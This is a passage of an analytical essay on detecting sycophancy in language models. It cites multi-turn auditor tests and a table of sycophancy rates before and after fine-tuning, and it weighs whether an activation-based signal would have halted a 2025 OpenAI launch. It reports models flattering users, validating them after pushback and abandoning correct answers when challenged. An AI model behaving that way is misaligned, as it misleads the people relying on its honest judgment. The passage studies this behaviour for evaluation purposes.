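Some sycophancy appears only after a user objects, so a first-turn projection cannot detect it. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had an AI auditor test models in simulated conversations of up to 30 turns. When they made the auditor's messages more realistic, both Claude models they examined tended to validate a sympathetic user who pushed back once, rather than stand by their original assessment.

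Sycophancy in first replies and in replies to objections can even change in opposite directions during training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* includes a test of open-ended advice, which scores first replies for behaviour such as validating the user or avoiding direct guidance. Another test counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when challenged. The table gives each base model's scores before and after supervised fine-tuning.

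| Model | Sycophancy in first replies to requests for advice | Correct answers abandoned under challenge |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% → 76.6% | 65.9% → 53.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% → 83.9% | 78.4% → 60.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% → 74.5% | 59.0% → 50.9% |

In SmolLM3, the fall in abandoned answers came from a training stage between these two checkpoints, and supervised fine-tuning then raised the rate again from 24.5%. The two tests differ in topic as well as turn, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of an objection. It does show that a result on one test can't substitute for a result on the other. OpenAI could have added a fixed second turn to the comparison, in which both checkpoints process the same candid reply about the café followed by the same hurt objection from its owner. A gap that appeared only after the objection would indicate that HH gave way more readily, even if its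 first replies had not changed.

This limitation is less serious for HH than it sounds. The complaints in April 2025 were largely about gushing praise for weak ideas, and the best-known example was probably a first reply, so the opening message was the right place to start looking.

### Would a clear signal have stopped the launch?

OpenAI launched HH despite its testers' misgivings. A measured rise in sycophancy would have been harder to set aside than their impressions, because it would have given the testers quantitative evidence.

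A projection on a trait direction would still have been unusual evidence in a product meeting. A manager who heard that the baseline had risen from 1.0 to 1.6 would reasonably ask whether users would notice, and whether the model had only become friendlier. The researchers would have had to show what HH wrote to answer either question, so a text score and ten bad replies would have made the case faster.

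OpenAI's treatment of GG is another reason for doubt. Even after a public embarrassment, the company accepted some known sycophancy in GG in exchange for its other improvements. It might have made the same trade with HH, which scored well on intelligence and was popular with the people who tried it.

Agreeing on a limit before seeing any results would probably have mattered more than whether OpenAI examined text or activations. Without a limit, a clear first-turn shift might have delayed HH, but it could just as easily have led OpenAI to add the instruction against flattery on launch day instead of two days later.
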